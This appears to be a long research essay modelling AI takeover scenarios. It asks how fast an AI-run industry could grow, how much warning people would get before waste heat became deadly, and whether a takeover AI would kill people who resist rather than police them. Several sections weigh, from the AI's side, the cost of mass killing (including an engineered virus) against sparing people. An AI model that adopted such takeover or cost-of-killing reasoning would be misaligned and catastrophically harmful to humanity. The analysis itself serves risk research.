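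The results hold up fairly well when the assumptions change. Even if robots and computers cost ten times as much, the economy with maintenance stops could double in about 18 months, before counting the other costs. Replacing fossil fuels makes more difference. Running entirely on electricity lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, or to 0.50 with nuclear power, before construction delays. An AI that did not mind wrecking the climate could burn coal to grow faster, but building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's remaining oil.

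Today's economy could not immediately grow at these rates, because it makes plenty of consumer goods but too few machine tools. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) projects that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AI becomes able to do all human work, and another two years to double again. Power plants need more equipment relative to their output than robot factories do, so they expand more slowly. This slow start would give people several years of warning, in which the economy was visibly changing but energy use was still far below a dangerous level.

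Later parts of the series let production methods change. Factories without people need no offices or canteens. They could also use cheap machines that wear out quickly, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the economy for most of its life. Some older methods, going back to 1947, would suit an economy with nearly free robots because they used more labour and less equipment. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is that the economy would double every four to eight months without any new technology.

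Energy then becomes the main obstacle. In an electrified economy with present-day solar power, the power supply takes about 1.6 years to make up for everything that went into building it, far longer than any other industry. Binder therefore sketches a solar panel that is little more than a plastic film and has to last only a year. With such panels, and the factories and transport to support them, the energy supply could double in ten days to a month. Chips and robots might well take longer. Only atomic-scale machines that used their power where they collected it might double in several days, so weekly doublings are near or beyond the limit of what the series considers possible.

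All of these are maximum rates. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about them in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on a forum, objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the whole calculation depends on whether robots will ever be able to do every job, and input-output tables cannot show that.

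### Why many economists expect much slower growth

Most forecasts of economic growth are far below a doubling every year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the American economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 leading economists. Although respondents expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, the median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, at which an economy doubles in 28 years.

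Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that AI's abilities are exploding but consider growth of 4% or 5% a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They accept that standard theory allows explosive growth once machines replace labour, but argue that in practice several conditions would all have to be met. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, people would have to keep spending on automated goods, and firms would need buyers and a reason to invest. AI would also have to speed up research without causing cyberattacks that destroyed much of the gain. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

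Much of the economists' case rests on what Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call weak links. Many tasks have to be done together, and those that improve slowly hold back the rest. A carmaker that gets free engines still has to pay for brakes. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would by itself make the country only about 2% richer. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to such bottlenecks, and quotes a forecast from Jones and Tonetti's work that output will be just 4% higher by 2040. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30%, because of earlier automation.

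Binder replies that a few leftover tasks would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings, less than half the number needed to make the climate deadly. To sustain growth beyond that point, the AI would have to automate the leftover tasks too, which Binder expects it would do by then.

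The two sides also measure different things, since economists forecast the money value of what people buy and sell, while Binder counts steel, machines and electricity. The economists' forecasts also describe a world that people still run. After an AI takeover, it would no longer matter whether customers preferred a human nurse, planning authorities approved a power plant, or anyone could afford the output. The remaining obstacles would be physical, such as scarce materials and work that robots could not yet do. So the economists' case is good evidence that there will be no industrial explosion while people remain in charge, at least for the next decade or so, but weaker evidence about what an AI could build afterwards. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, since someone who damages one link can bring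 down the whole chain.

### From doubling time to warning time

With a steady doubling time, the warning time follows from a short formula:

warning time = doublings left × doubling time

The number of doublings left is log₂(deadly level/present level). The deadly level used here is 42 watts per square metre, which by Balbi and Lingam's formula would eventually warm the Earth by 12 kelvins and make large regions too hot for people.

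An industry at a tenth of the deadly level is only log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings away from it, wherever that level lies. An industry at a hundredth of the level has about 6.6 doublings left, so a sign that appears at a hundredth of the level instead of a tenth gives twice as much warning.

The formula has to change if growth speeds up, because later doublings then take less time than earlier ones. The industry in the earlier example, which starts with one-year doublings and halves its doubling time after every three, would complete ten doublings in a little over five years. The last 3.3 would take about eight months, but someone who assumed a steady one doubling a year would have expected them to take more than three years.

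### How the ocean delays the heat

The formula is roughly right for slow growth but underestimates the warning time for fast growth. The deadly level is based on industry releasing the same amount of heat until temperatures settle, which takes years. An industry that doubles every week does not stay at any one level that long.

With weekly doublings, the sea would warm by 12 kelvins after about 16 or 17 doublings instead of ten, because winds and waves mix the top 50 to 100 metres of water. Warming 50 metres of seawater by 12 kelvins takes about 1.75 billion joules for each square metre of the Earth's surface, including land. At any point, an industry that doubles every week has released about ten days' worth of heat at its current rate. To have released 1.75 billion joules per square metre, it must be giving off about 2,000 watts per square metre. Today's figure is 0.04, so this takes 15.6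 doublings. Warming 100 metres takes one more doubling.

For other doubling times, the number of extra doublings is log₂(1 + 0.69C/(λT)). C is the heat needed to warm the ocean layer by one kelvin, about 146 million joules per square metre of the Earth's surface for a layer 50 metres deep. λ is the extra heat the planet radiates for each kelvin of warming, about 3.5 watts per square metre, and T is the doubling time in seconds.

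| Doubling time | Ten doublings from today's energy use | From a tenth of the deadly level, ignoring the ocean | From a tenth of the deadly level, with 50–100 m of ocean to warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 3.3 years | 4.3–4.8 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 20 months | 29–33 months |
| 6 weeks | 60 weeks | 20 weeks | 39–44 weeks |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 9–10 weeks |

The ocean adds about a year to the warning when the industry doubles yearly and about six weeks when it doubles weekly. Over several years some heat would sink below 100 metres, so the figures in the top row are a little low. In the weekly case the figures could be too high, because warm water floats and a hot surface layer might not mix down to 50 metres in time. Each halving of the depth would shorten the warning by about a week.

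Once the sea had warmed by 12 kelvins, the warming would roughly double with each further doubling of the industry. People in the cooler regions would have about a year longer than everyone else in the slowest case, and about a week longer in the fastest.

### Why land, air and food could fail first

People live on land and breathe air, and both heat up faster than the sea. Warming the whole atmosphere by one degree takes about as much heat as warming the top three or four metres of the ocean by the same amount. Heat sinks only about a metre into dry ground in a few weeks. If factories on land doubled every week and released their heat into the air, and none of it reached the water, they could warm the air by 12 kelvins after about 12 doublings, roughly a month before the sea caught up. Winds would carry some of the heat out over the water, so the actual time would fall between those for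 the air and the sea. An AI that cooled its plants with seawater would heat the ocean first and keep the land cooler for longer.

Crops could fail before the heat killed people directly, because they can't be moved into shade or air conditioning, and a few hot days while a cereal is flowering can ruin much of the harvest. If harvests can withstand only half as much warming as people can, they would fail about one doubling earlier, and if they can withstand only a quarter, about two doublings earlier. With yearly doublings, famine would start one or two years before the heat itself became deadly.

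In the fast cases, heat could kill many people before hunger does. Weekly doublings could take the climate from harmless to deadly within ten weeks, while the world's grain stocks cover a few months of consumption. People would still need access to that grain, though, and the AI might be using the fuel that trucks need to deliver it.

Binder thinks solar panels could multiply faster than any other energy supply, and nuclear plants are large and slow to build. But a solar-powered industry would run out of land before it overheated the planet. If its panels doubled every week, they would go from covering half the land to covering all of it in seven days. Weekly doublings could overheat the ocean only if the AI had something like fusion plants that it could build as quickly as plastic film.

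### Whether people could use the warning

The table gives physical warning, which is the time before conditions become deadly. Usable warning is shorter because people have to notice the expansion and agree on its cause while they can still do something about it.

Suppose governments need three months to collect and check the figures, three more to agree on what they mean, and a year to carry out a response, for a total of 18 months. Starting from a tenth of the deadly level, with the ocean included, people would have about three years left if the industry doubled yearly and about one year if it doubled every six months. If it doubled every six weeks, time would run out before governments finished responding. These assumed delays are optimistic by the standards of climate policy. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 but did not adopt the Paris Agreement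 until 2015.

Temperature would be a poor warning sign. If the industry doubled every year, the sea surface would have warmed by about half a degree by the time the industry reached a tenth of the deadly level. Scientists could measure that warming but might at first confuse it with ordinary global warming. If the industry doubled every week, the sea surface would have warmed by about a fortieth of a degree at most. The industry itself would be obvious by then, because it would be using about a hundred times as much energy as the world does today. Orders for machine tools, electricity use and the number of factories that run without staff would be earlier and more useful signs.

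Early signs are also easy to misread. Binder expects investors to rush into robot factories, prices of physical goods to rise, and perhaps more people to take factory jobs while the boom lasts. Most of those involved would see this as prosperity. Official statistics might not help much, because the detailed American input-output tables take years to compile, and the most recent ones cover 2017.

An AI takeover would make it much harder to act on a warning, because the AI systems would then control the power plants that people would want to switch off. A warning after the takeover might help people dig shelters or store food, but governments could no longer stop construction through an ordinary decision. Warning is most valuable before a takeover, and how much people get depends on how soon they recognise that they are losing control, which cannot be estimated from doubling times.

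### What the indicators show now

Economic data for 2026 show little sign of an industrial explosion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 measures of the American economy and compares each with the range expected from its history before 2020. A measure counts as mild evidence of a transformation if it is higher than 80% of that range, and as strong evidence if it is higher than 95%. On 1 July 2026, six measures were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The one change from an earlier reading was in real interest rates, which moved from neutral to mild evidence.

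Six of the 12 measures are in the top fifth of their range, compared with the two or three expected by chance. But several of them tend to rise together, and the two strong ones, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have been rising for a long time. Output, productivity and total energy use are growing at ordinary rates, and electricity generation is growing slightly faster than usual.

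The measure closest to Binder's scenario is the share of a product's price that pays for capital instead of labour across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid human work at any stage. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) is a Federal Reserve staff paper that mostly uses evidence up to June. It reports that investment in data centres has climbed sharply and memory chips have become more expensive, but AI's effects on employment and productivity still look small. People are paying for the data centres and building them, so the boom is not evidence of industry that can copy itself.

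A fast start would also be slow to show up in national totals. The Stanford tracker is updated monthly and averages its measures over a year, which filters out noise but delays the signal. After ten months, an automated industry that began by using a thousandth of America's electricity and doubled every six weeks would still use only about an eighth as much as the whole country does now. Eighteen weeks later, it would need more electricity than the country generates today.

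## Whether people would still be ignored once they resisted

The scenarios so far assume that people do nothing to prevent the heat and famine that kill them. In reality, people would try to stop the construction, and once they started blowing up power lines, an AI that had ignored them would have a practical reason to get rid of them. If it killed them to protect its power supply, their deaths would no longer be a side effect of industry.

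### Levin's argument

Levin, a writer on AI, made this case in a 2026 forum post responding to Redwood Research's essay on deaths after an AI takeover. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People see that industrial growth is going to boil the oceans.
2. Since they expect to die anyway, they fight back desperately.
3. If they act early enough, they defeat the AI before it gains a decisive advantage.
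4. If they act too late, the AI exterminates them to end the threat.

Levin concludes that billions of people would die purely incidentally only if two unlikely conditions were both met. People would have to lose all their power almost instantly, before they could fight. The AI would also have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, even though a bloodier takeover would probably take less effort, yet care so little that it let its factories kill billions.

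The first two steps are believable, but both conditions are stricter than necessary. People only have to lose their power before they recognise the danger, even if the loss is gradual. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people give it away over several years, many of them gladly.

The second condition depends on whether a bloodless takeover would be harder than a violent one. If it were easier, an AI that cared nothing for people would choose it anyway and could later overheat them without any change of attitude. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies for a while, and adds in the comments that coups are surprisingly bloodless, often because that works best for the plotters. Other commenters object that coup leaders avoid bloodshed because they want a population to rule or fear sanctions on the minerals they hope to sell,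 and that neither concern would restrain an AI. That weakens the comparison with coups, but an AI whose power plants still needed human staff would have its own reason to keep people alive.

### The threat of a rival AI

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people could build a rival superintelligence. That would give an AI a reason to kill them even if they never fought it and the planet stayed cool.

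The AI could watch people instead of killing them. Soares thinks killing would be much easier, because to monitor people the AI would have to catch every attempt to build a rival while they tried to outwit it.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on advanced AI, disputes this in the comments under the post. He argues that a society of AI systems could assign several superintelligent police to each person, and that the same systems could run people's homes and local machinery. He estimates that this would take few resources compared with keeping human bodies alive, and far less than a trillionth of the society's total. The police would be copies of AI systems and robots that the society already used everywhere else.

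The share of an AI's resources that policing would take depends on how large its industry has grown. An advanced AI chip today draws about a kilowatt. One chip for each of eight billion people would need 8 terawatts, or two-fifths of the world's present energy use. After ten doublings of energy use, the same chips would need only 0.04% of the total. An AI that captured the Sun's whole output could run nearly 50 such chips per person on a trillionth of its energy. Shulman's claim therefore works well for a civilisation spread across the solar system, but policing could take a large share of the energy available to an AI that had only just taken over the Earth. More efficient chips would reduce that share, and the AI could also confiscate people's computers instead of watching everyone who might use them.

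Confiscation would make a rival hard to build, because training a leading AI system takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. If people learned to build powerful AI with much less equipment, the controls would have to be stricter. Even then, a rival built in secret would start with almost none of the world's factories or power plants, so it would have to be far more capable than the AI in charge or stay hidden for a long time.

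### Whether killing would be the cheapest choice

Christiano argues in another comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict, especially for a weak AI. He considers the benefit negligible for a very powerful one. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and still face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from people.

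Shulman and Christiano make a strong case that an AI with slight care would have no need to kill people once it was powerful. Their arguments are weaker for an AI that is completely indifferent, because it would compare the cost of sparing people with the cost of killing them, however small both were. In simplified form, it would choose the smallest of three costs:

- K is the cost of killing everyone, including any damage people do while they fight back.
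- M is the cost of policing people for as long as they live.
- p × L is the expected cost of leaving them alone, where p is the chance that they do serious damage and L is the size of the loss.

For a very powerful AI, all three could be tiny. If killing people took a millionth of the resources that policing them did, an indifferent AI would kill them, even if policing used only a trillionth of its resources. An AI that cared slightly about people would police them instead.

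An indifferent AI wouldn't always have reason to kill people who resisted, though. If it already guarded its factories against other AI systems, it might be able to keep people out with almost no extra effort. And if its industry was about to make the planet unlivable, people would be a threat for only a few more months. A separate campaign to kill them could easily use more resources than the AI would lose to their resistance in that time.

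These comparisons assume that the AI weighs the downsides of its actions sensibly. Levin doubts that a rogue AI would, because today's systems usually defy people after lapsing into a deluded or openly malicious persona. Levin therefore expects some AI takeovers to involve deliberate killing even when it has downsides or risks for the AI. Such cases would make people's prospects worse, but they are weak evidence about what an indifferent AI would do, because an AI that wanted to kill people would no longer be indifferent to them.

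### A weak AI with slow expansion

An AI is weak here if people could still defeat it, for instance by cutting off electricity to its data centres. Such an AI would not yet have completed a takeover, because people would still hold a good deal of power. Slow expansion means its energy use doubles about once a year. A weak AI that expands fast doesn't need a separate case, because owning an industry that doubled every week would soon make it strong.

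People would have the best chance of resisting in this case, because they would have years to notice the growth and the AI would still depend on chips, power stations and probably human workers. A commenter under Redwood Research's essay argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to guard against missiles, sabotage and a competing AI. Its best plan might be to release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people, since the rest of its plan would be simpler and less likely to go wrong with most of humanity dead.

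Greenblatt replied that mass killing during a takeover might also make things harder for the AI, because the results would be unpredictable and survivors could respond more forcefully. An AI that waited could build up control gradually, until killing people would hardly affect its chances of success. Greenblatt also asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's odds much more than killing 30%.

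The commenter and Greenblatt could each be right about different stages of a takeover. Before robots can run the mines and power plants, killing the workers would cut off the AI's own supplies. Once the AI controls everything, people are a minor threat. The risk of mass killing is probably highest in between, when the AI no longer needs people but still has reason to fear them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes it as likely that people would survive without power but with a decent quality of life, and similarly places the remaining risk of catastrophe or extinction in the transitional period.

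Several weak AI systems would be more dangerous than one, even if most of them had no use for mass killing. Redwood Research points out that the more rogue systems there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from something like a pandemic. An attempt could kill many people and still fail, and the survivors would then probably watch every other AI much more closely.

Resistance could also make a weak AI less harmful, an outcome that Levin's argument leaves out. An indifferent AI would want to avoid losing a power station, even though it doesn't care whether farmers die. If governments could credibly threaten to bomb its data centres whenever it took over farmland, it would have a reason to build in the desert instead. That protection would last only as long as the threat did, so people would have to use the time to regain control.

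Few of the deaths in this case would be incidental. A slowly growing industry would probably still be too small to overheat the planet by the time one side won. If people won, they could stop the expansion. If the AI won by killing people, or by carrying out threats to make them surrender, those deaths would be deliberate.

### A strong AI with slow expansion

If a strong AI expanded slowly, people could watch the danger grow for years without being able to stop it. With yearly doublings, they would have more than four years left after waste heat reached a tenth of the deadly level. They could still cut cables, hide equipment and try to build a rival AI, but they would no longer have armies able to defeat the system in charge.

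The long wait makes Soares's argument more relevant, because each year gives people more chances to build a rival and adds to the resources the AI must spend watching them. If the AI cares slightly about people, it could spend resources on policing them and still let them live. If it is completely indifferent, it might respond to resistance by tolerating some sabotage, taking away people's computers or killing everyone, depending on which took the fewest resources.

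Deaths caused by an AI's response to resistance would be hard to classify. Suppose the AI shut down the electricity grid to stop people from building a rival, and people died when cities ran out of food and water. Those deaths would be incidental under the definitions used here, because the AI would have achieved its aim just as well if everyone had lived. If it cut off their food so that fewer people were left to rebel, the deaths would be deliberate. People in the cities might not be able to tell the difference. A researcher estimating the risk from AI that doesn't kill people deliberately has to decide which of these deaths to exclude.

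An AI could kill some people deliberately and others incidentally in the same catastrophe. For example, it might kill a few thousand saboteurs, ignore everyone else and later overheat the planet. Nearly all the deaths would then be incidental, even though people had fought back. Levin's argument depends on the AI treating resistance as a reason to exterminate everyone, but an AI with very secure factories might use fewer resources by stopping only the people who attacked them.

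### A strong AI with fast expansion

Purely incidental mass death is easiest to imagine when the AI is strong and its industry doubles every week. People would have only nine or ten weeks after waste heat reached a tenth of the deadly level. Some would riot or attack whatever machines they could reach, but they would hardly have time to organise a war. The heat would soon end the resistance, so the AI would have little reason to change its plans, and almost all the deaths would be incidental.

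This case also meets both of Levin's conditions, and it does not require the AI to have a finely balanced attitude towards people. An AI strong enough to disempower everyone almost instantly could probably do so without killing them, because nobody could resist much. The two conditions are therefore not independent, and multiplying their probabilities would make this outcome look less likely than it is.

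The commenter who expects an AI to use a virus partly agrees. They think a takeover could plausibly avoid extinction only if a single AI improved so quickly that it could easily leave people alive, and they add that Greenblatt is among those who find such sudden leaps least plausible. *But why would the AI kill us?* records a similar disagreement. Soares doesn't expect the drawn-out wars between AI systems that worry Christiano, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage.

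Even if Soares is right about the takeover, Binder's work suggests that the industry might not be able to double every week. If energy use doubled every six weeks, people would have about 40 weeks from the same starting point. That is long enough for repeated sabotage, but probably not for building a rival from scratch. The AI might need to deal with some saboteurs, but it would still gain little by killing everyone a few months before the heat would kill them anyway.

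### When a longer warning could make things worse

More warning is useful while people can still win, because they can use the time to shut down data centres, deter the AI or prepare shelters. After they lose control, more warning may also endanger them. With four years to prepare, people could store food, but they could also organise sabotage and try to build another AI. Such efforts would rarely stop the AI's construction work, and they could give the AI a reason to kill people it would otherwise have ignored.

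People could not easily avoid this danger by agreeing to stay peaceful. A few saboteurs might lead the AI to treat everyone as a threat if telling peaceful people from dangerous ones took more resources than killing them all. An AI that cared slightly about people might make the distinction anyway, but a completely indifferent one would do so only if it saved resources.

Some preparations would look more threatening to an AI than others. A barn full of grain is no danger to it. A bunker with its own reactor, workshops and computers could keep people alive for much longer, but it would also be a good place to build a rival AI. Leaving out the computers might make an attack less likely, but would make the air and water systems harder to run.

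## Whether refuges could keep people alive

Many people live in places where an attacker would hardly bother to go, and some forecasters consider this a strong reason to expect survivors. They made this argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with good records on shorter-range questions) and 89 experts. Hadshar and the institute collected the teams' reasons for their AI forecasts.

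### The argument from remoteness

One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to isolated peoples who need nothing from the rest of the world. Another considered an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a stock example of a trivial goal with terrible consequences. It thought even this AI was unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for people to use as material. A third team compared remote tribes to raccoons, which people don't try to exterminate because they pose little threat.

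The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, so it would have counted humanity as extinct even if the last thousand people were still alive in a bunker.

The argument for refuges is strongest against an AI that sets out to kill everyone, because hunting down scattered people takes a lot of effort. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that participants may have rated AI as the greatest extinction risk because it could hunt down survivors. An indifferent AI would not hunt anyone, but being hard to find would not protect people in remote places from a warming atmosphere.

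One team of forecasters imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined one that cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, on the website AISafety.info, bases its answer mainly on such side effects. A nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius and antibodies can stop a pandemic, but a growing industry might not stop until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system.

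The reply is convincing for heat, altered air and lost sunlight, which affect the whole planet. It is weaker for lost farmland, since people who live by hunting don't need farms. The forecasters' examples would still do badly. The Sahara is one of the best places on Earth for solar panels. Most isolated peoples live in the Amazon, where the air is already hot and humid, so they would be among the first unable to shed body heat. People in cold regions would last longer, but few of them live without fuel and goods from elsewhere.

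The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the difficulty of killing everyone as one of the main disagreements between people who were worried about AI and people who were not. If the AI is indifferent, survival depends more on how long people can live cut off from a planet that no longer supports them than on how hard they are to kill.

### Disasters that end and disasters that do not

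Most research on refuges concerns shocks such as nuclear wars, pandemics and asteroid impacts. Beckstead (2015) argues in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when nobody else could. Many disasters do not meet these conditions. Hurricanes leave far too many survivors for a refuge to matter, and climate change does damage that lasts too long for one to help. Beckstead finds refuges most promising in food crises and social collapse, when they could keep a well-supplied group isolated and organised.

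Beckstead also rules out refuges against runaway AI, because such a powerful hostile force could easily destroy any survivors. That reason doesn't apply to an indifferent AI, which wouldn't try to dig anyone out. But its industry would do lasting environmental damage, and Beckstead expects refuges to be of little use against damage of that kind.

Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, are more optimistic about refuges in general. They expect new technology to make engineered pandemics and radioactive contamination more likely, and they think submarines could help against both. But they too exclude malicious superintelligence and runaway warming. They think a submarine might get its crew through a short period at 50 to 70 °C, but that a refuge is no use if the biosphere takes more than 10 to 50 years to recover.

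Today's shelters suit short emergencies. Beckstead reports that Switzerland has 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for its whole population and food for four and a half months. Government and private shelters elsewhere generally hold no more than about a year's food. Those supplies could be enough after a shock, when conditions start to improve, but conditions would keep getting worse as an AI's industry grew, because each doubling would make the planet hotter.

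A refuge from industrial heat would have to produce its own food and air until the industry stopped and the Earth cooled. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) calls complete isolation from the Earth's surface the gold standard for a refuge, and identifies the problems this creates, including how to make food without farmland and how to get rid of heat underground.

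### Food and cooling for 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people live in an underground refuge and each needs 100 watts of food energy, or 100 kilowatts in total. According to *Efficient alternative food systems for earth and space*, bacteria that feed on hydrogen can turn 18% of the electricity supplied into food, compared with 4% for microalgae grown under lamps. The refuge would therefore need about 560 kilowatts of electricity to feed everyone on bacteria, or 2,500 on algae. Ordinary crops would need 20,000 kilowatts of light if they stored half a percent of it as food.

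*Food production in space from CO2 using microbial electrosynthesis* gives a similar figure for a related method, which would feed five astronauts on 3.45 kilowatts. At that rate, 1,000 people would need 690 kilowatts, and they would be eating rather more. The figures show that the energy supply is manageable, but not that people would stay healthy, because no group has lived for years on food made mostly in these ways.

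Suppose that air, water, lighting and workshops take another kilowatt per person. The total is then about 1,560 kilowatts with bacteria or 3,500 with algae, and nearly all of it ends up as heat inside the refuge. The residents' body heat is already included, because it comes from the food. The power needed to pump this heat out is

cooling power = H × (Th − Tc)/(0.4 × Tc)

- H is the heat to remove, here 1,560 or 3,500 kilowatts.
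- Tc is the temperature at which the machinery collects the heat. At 288 kelvins (15 °C), it could keep the rooms at about 25 °C.
- Th is the temperature at which it releases the heat, here 10 kelvins above the temperature outside.
- The 0.4 assumes that the machinery performs 40% as well as the laws of thermodynamics allow.

When it is 57 °C outside, Th is 340 kelvins, and removing each kilowatt of heat takes 0.45 kilowatts of electricity. The first two temperatures in the table are the worldwide averages after 12 and 42 kelvins of warming. Balbi and Lingam use these amounts of warming as thresholds for heat stress and the loss of the oceans.

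| Temperature outside | Cooling power, bacteria (kW) | Total power, bacteria (kW) | Cooling power, algae (kW) | Total power, algae (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 °C | 300 | 1,850 | 670 | 4,170 |
| 57 °C | 700 | 2,260 | 1,580 | 5,080 |
| 100 °C | 1,280 | 2,840 | 2,890 | 6,390 |

Even if it were 100 °C outside, cooling would less than double the refuge's electricity use. The residents could save more power by eating bacteria instead of algae than by moving somewhere cooler. But being able to survive at 100 °C would give them little extra time if the industry kept growing. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, the average temperature would rise from 27 °C to 100 °C after the industry's energy use doubled just over three times.

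### Where the heat would go

Finding somewhere to put the heat is harder than finding the power to pump it. A reactor that turned a third of its heat into electricity would produce 6 megawatts of heat to generate 2 megawatts of electricity. The residents could release all the heat at the surface, but their cooling equipment would be exposed to whatever was happening there.

They could also store the heat in the surrounding rock. A cubic metre of rock absorbs about 110 megajoules as it warms by 50 kelvins, so 6 megawatts would heat 1.7 million cubic metres in a year, equal to a cube about 120 metres on each side. After ten years, the sides would be nearly 260 metres long.

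Rock conducts heat so slowly that the pipes would have to run throughout this cube. According to *An Earth Heat Sink Concept for Underground Power Sources* (Garg, 1973), a US Navy study, a sealed diesel plant that gives off about one megawatt of heat needs 16 to 20 kilometres of pipe buried in soil to run for one to three weeks. Carefully chosen soil would roughly halve the length. Garg also mentions an earlier test of a rock heat store, in which heat and moisture caused severe structural failures. Storing heat in the ground could therefore get a refuge through an emergency, but it would be a poor way to cool one for decades.

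Baum and colleagues suggest cooling a refuge by building it near running groundwater or inside a glacier. Groundwater flowing at about 140 litres a second could carry away 6 megawatts of heat while warming by 10°C. In a glacier, the same heat would melt around 570,000 tonnes of ice a year. The cooling would fail if the groundwater stopped flowing or the ice ran out.

The rock would at least protect the refuge from the heat above. Eos' *Underground Heat Could Be a Problem or a Perk for Chicago Buildings* notes that heat enters the ground from buried structures and from the air, but it travels slowly. After 80 years, the ground 100 metres down would have warmed by about a sixth as much as the surface. For the first few decades, the refuge's own heat would be a greater danger than heat from the surface. Digging much deeper would not help, because the ground gets hotter with depth. Turchin and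 Green put the increase at about 25 °C per kilometre and consider shelters more than a kilometre down extremely difficult to build.

### Air, spare parts and enough people

The equipment that made the food could also refresh the air. Turning carbon dioxide and water into food releases oxygen, roughly as much as people use when they digest it. Plants do this too, but *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that cleaning the air with plants would take far more space and power than using machines.

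Growing plants for food would also require a large underground farm. A greenhouse design in *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* feeds 18 people from 528 square metres, while *Space Farm Electrical Requirements* describes a farm that feeds 61 people per hectare. At those rates, 1,000 people would need between 3 and 16 hectares of lit floor.

No real system has recycled everything. In the Lunar Palace 1 experiment, three people lived for 105 days in a sealed habitat with plants and insects. *Use of Photobioreactors in Regenerative Life Support Systems for Human Space Exploration* reports that the habitat recycled all its oxygen and water but produced only 55% of the food and recovered about a fifth of the nitrogen in urine.

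A simulated system did better, recycling 99.4% of its material. If each person used 30 kilograms of air, water and food a day and the system lost 0.6% of it, 1,000 people would need about 65 tonnes of new supplies a year. A large shelter could store a century's worth, about 6,500 tonnes, if its builders knew which substances would run short.

Spare parts are a more serious problem. Turchin and Green estimate that a submarine can last about five years without a port overhaul. An underground shelter could have bigger workshops and avoid seawater corrosion, but its pumps, seals and electronics would still wear out, and the reactor would eventually need fuel. A thousand people could repair many things, but they could not run the mines, refineries and chip factories that make the parts.

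Having enough people to continue the population is easier. Beckstead cites estimates that fewer than 100 founders settled Polynesia. Turchin and Green also mention a rule of thumb from ecology that a population needs at least 50 breeding members to avoid harmful inbreeding and 500 to adapt over the long term. A refuge of 1,000 people could meet both thresholds.

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Beckstead discusses, suggests populating refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because a refuge would hold too few people to maintain an industrial society. That makes sense if the survivors can soon go outside. In a sealed shelter on an overheated planet, they would have nothing to hunt and would need complicated machines every day, with too few people to run the industry that maintains them.

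### Islands, ice, the sea and space

Islands have done well in studies of other disasters. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) finds Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most resilient to a sudden loss of sunlight. Even New Zealand could break down quickly without trade, because its energy supply has weaknesses and it cannot make some essential components. For pandemics, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* scores Australia 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

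The ranking would change if the danger were heat. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands are already hot and humid, so they would be among the first to become unlivable. Iceland averages about 5 °C, so 12 kelvins of warming would make it about as warm as the Mediterranean is now, but one more doubling of industry would make it as hot as the tropics. A cold island could therefore stay livable for one or two more doublings of industry than a hot one, but its distance from the mainland would not protect it from heat.

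People could still work outside in the interior of Antarctica after most of the world had become too hot, because the South Pole averages almost −50 °C. They would need to bring or make all their food, and the ice under them would eventually melt. If industry levelled off at 42 watts of waste heat per square metre and the ice absorbed its full share, two kilometres of ice would take over 400 years to melt. If industry instead kept doubling every year from that level, the ice would be gone in about eight years.

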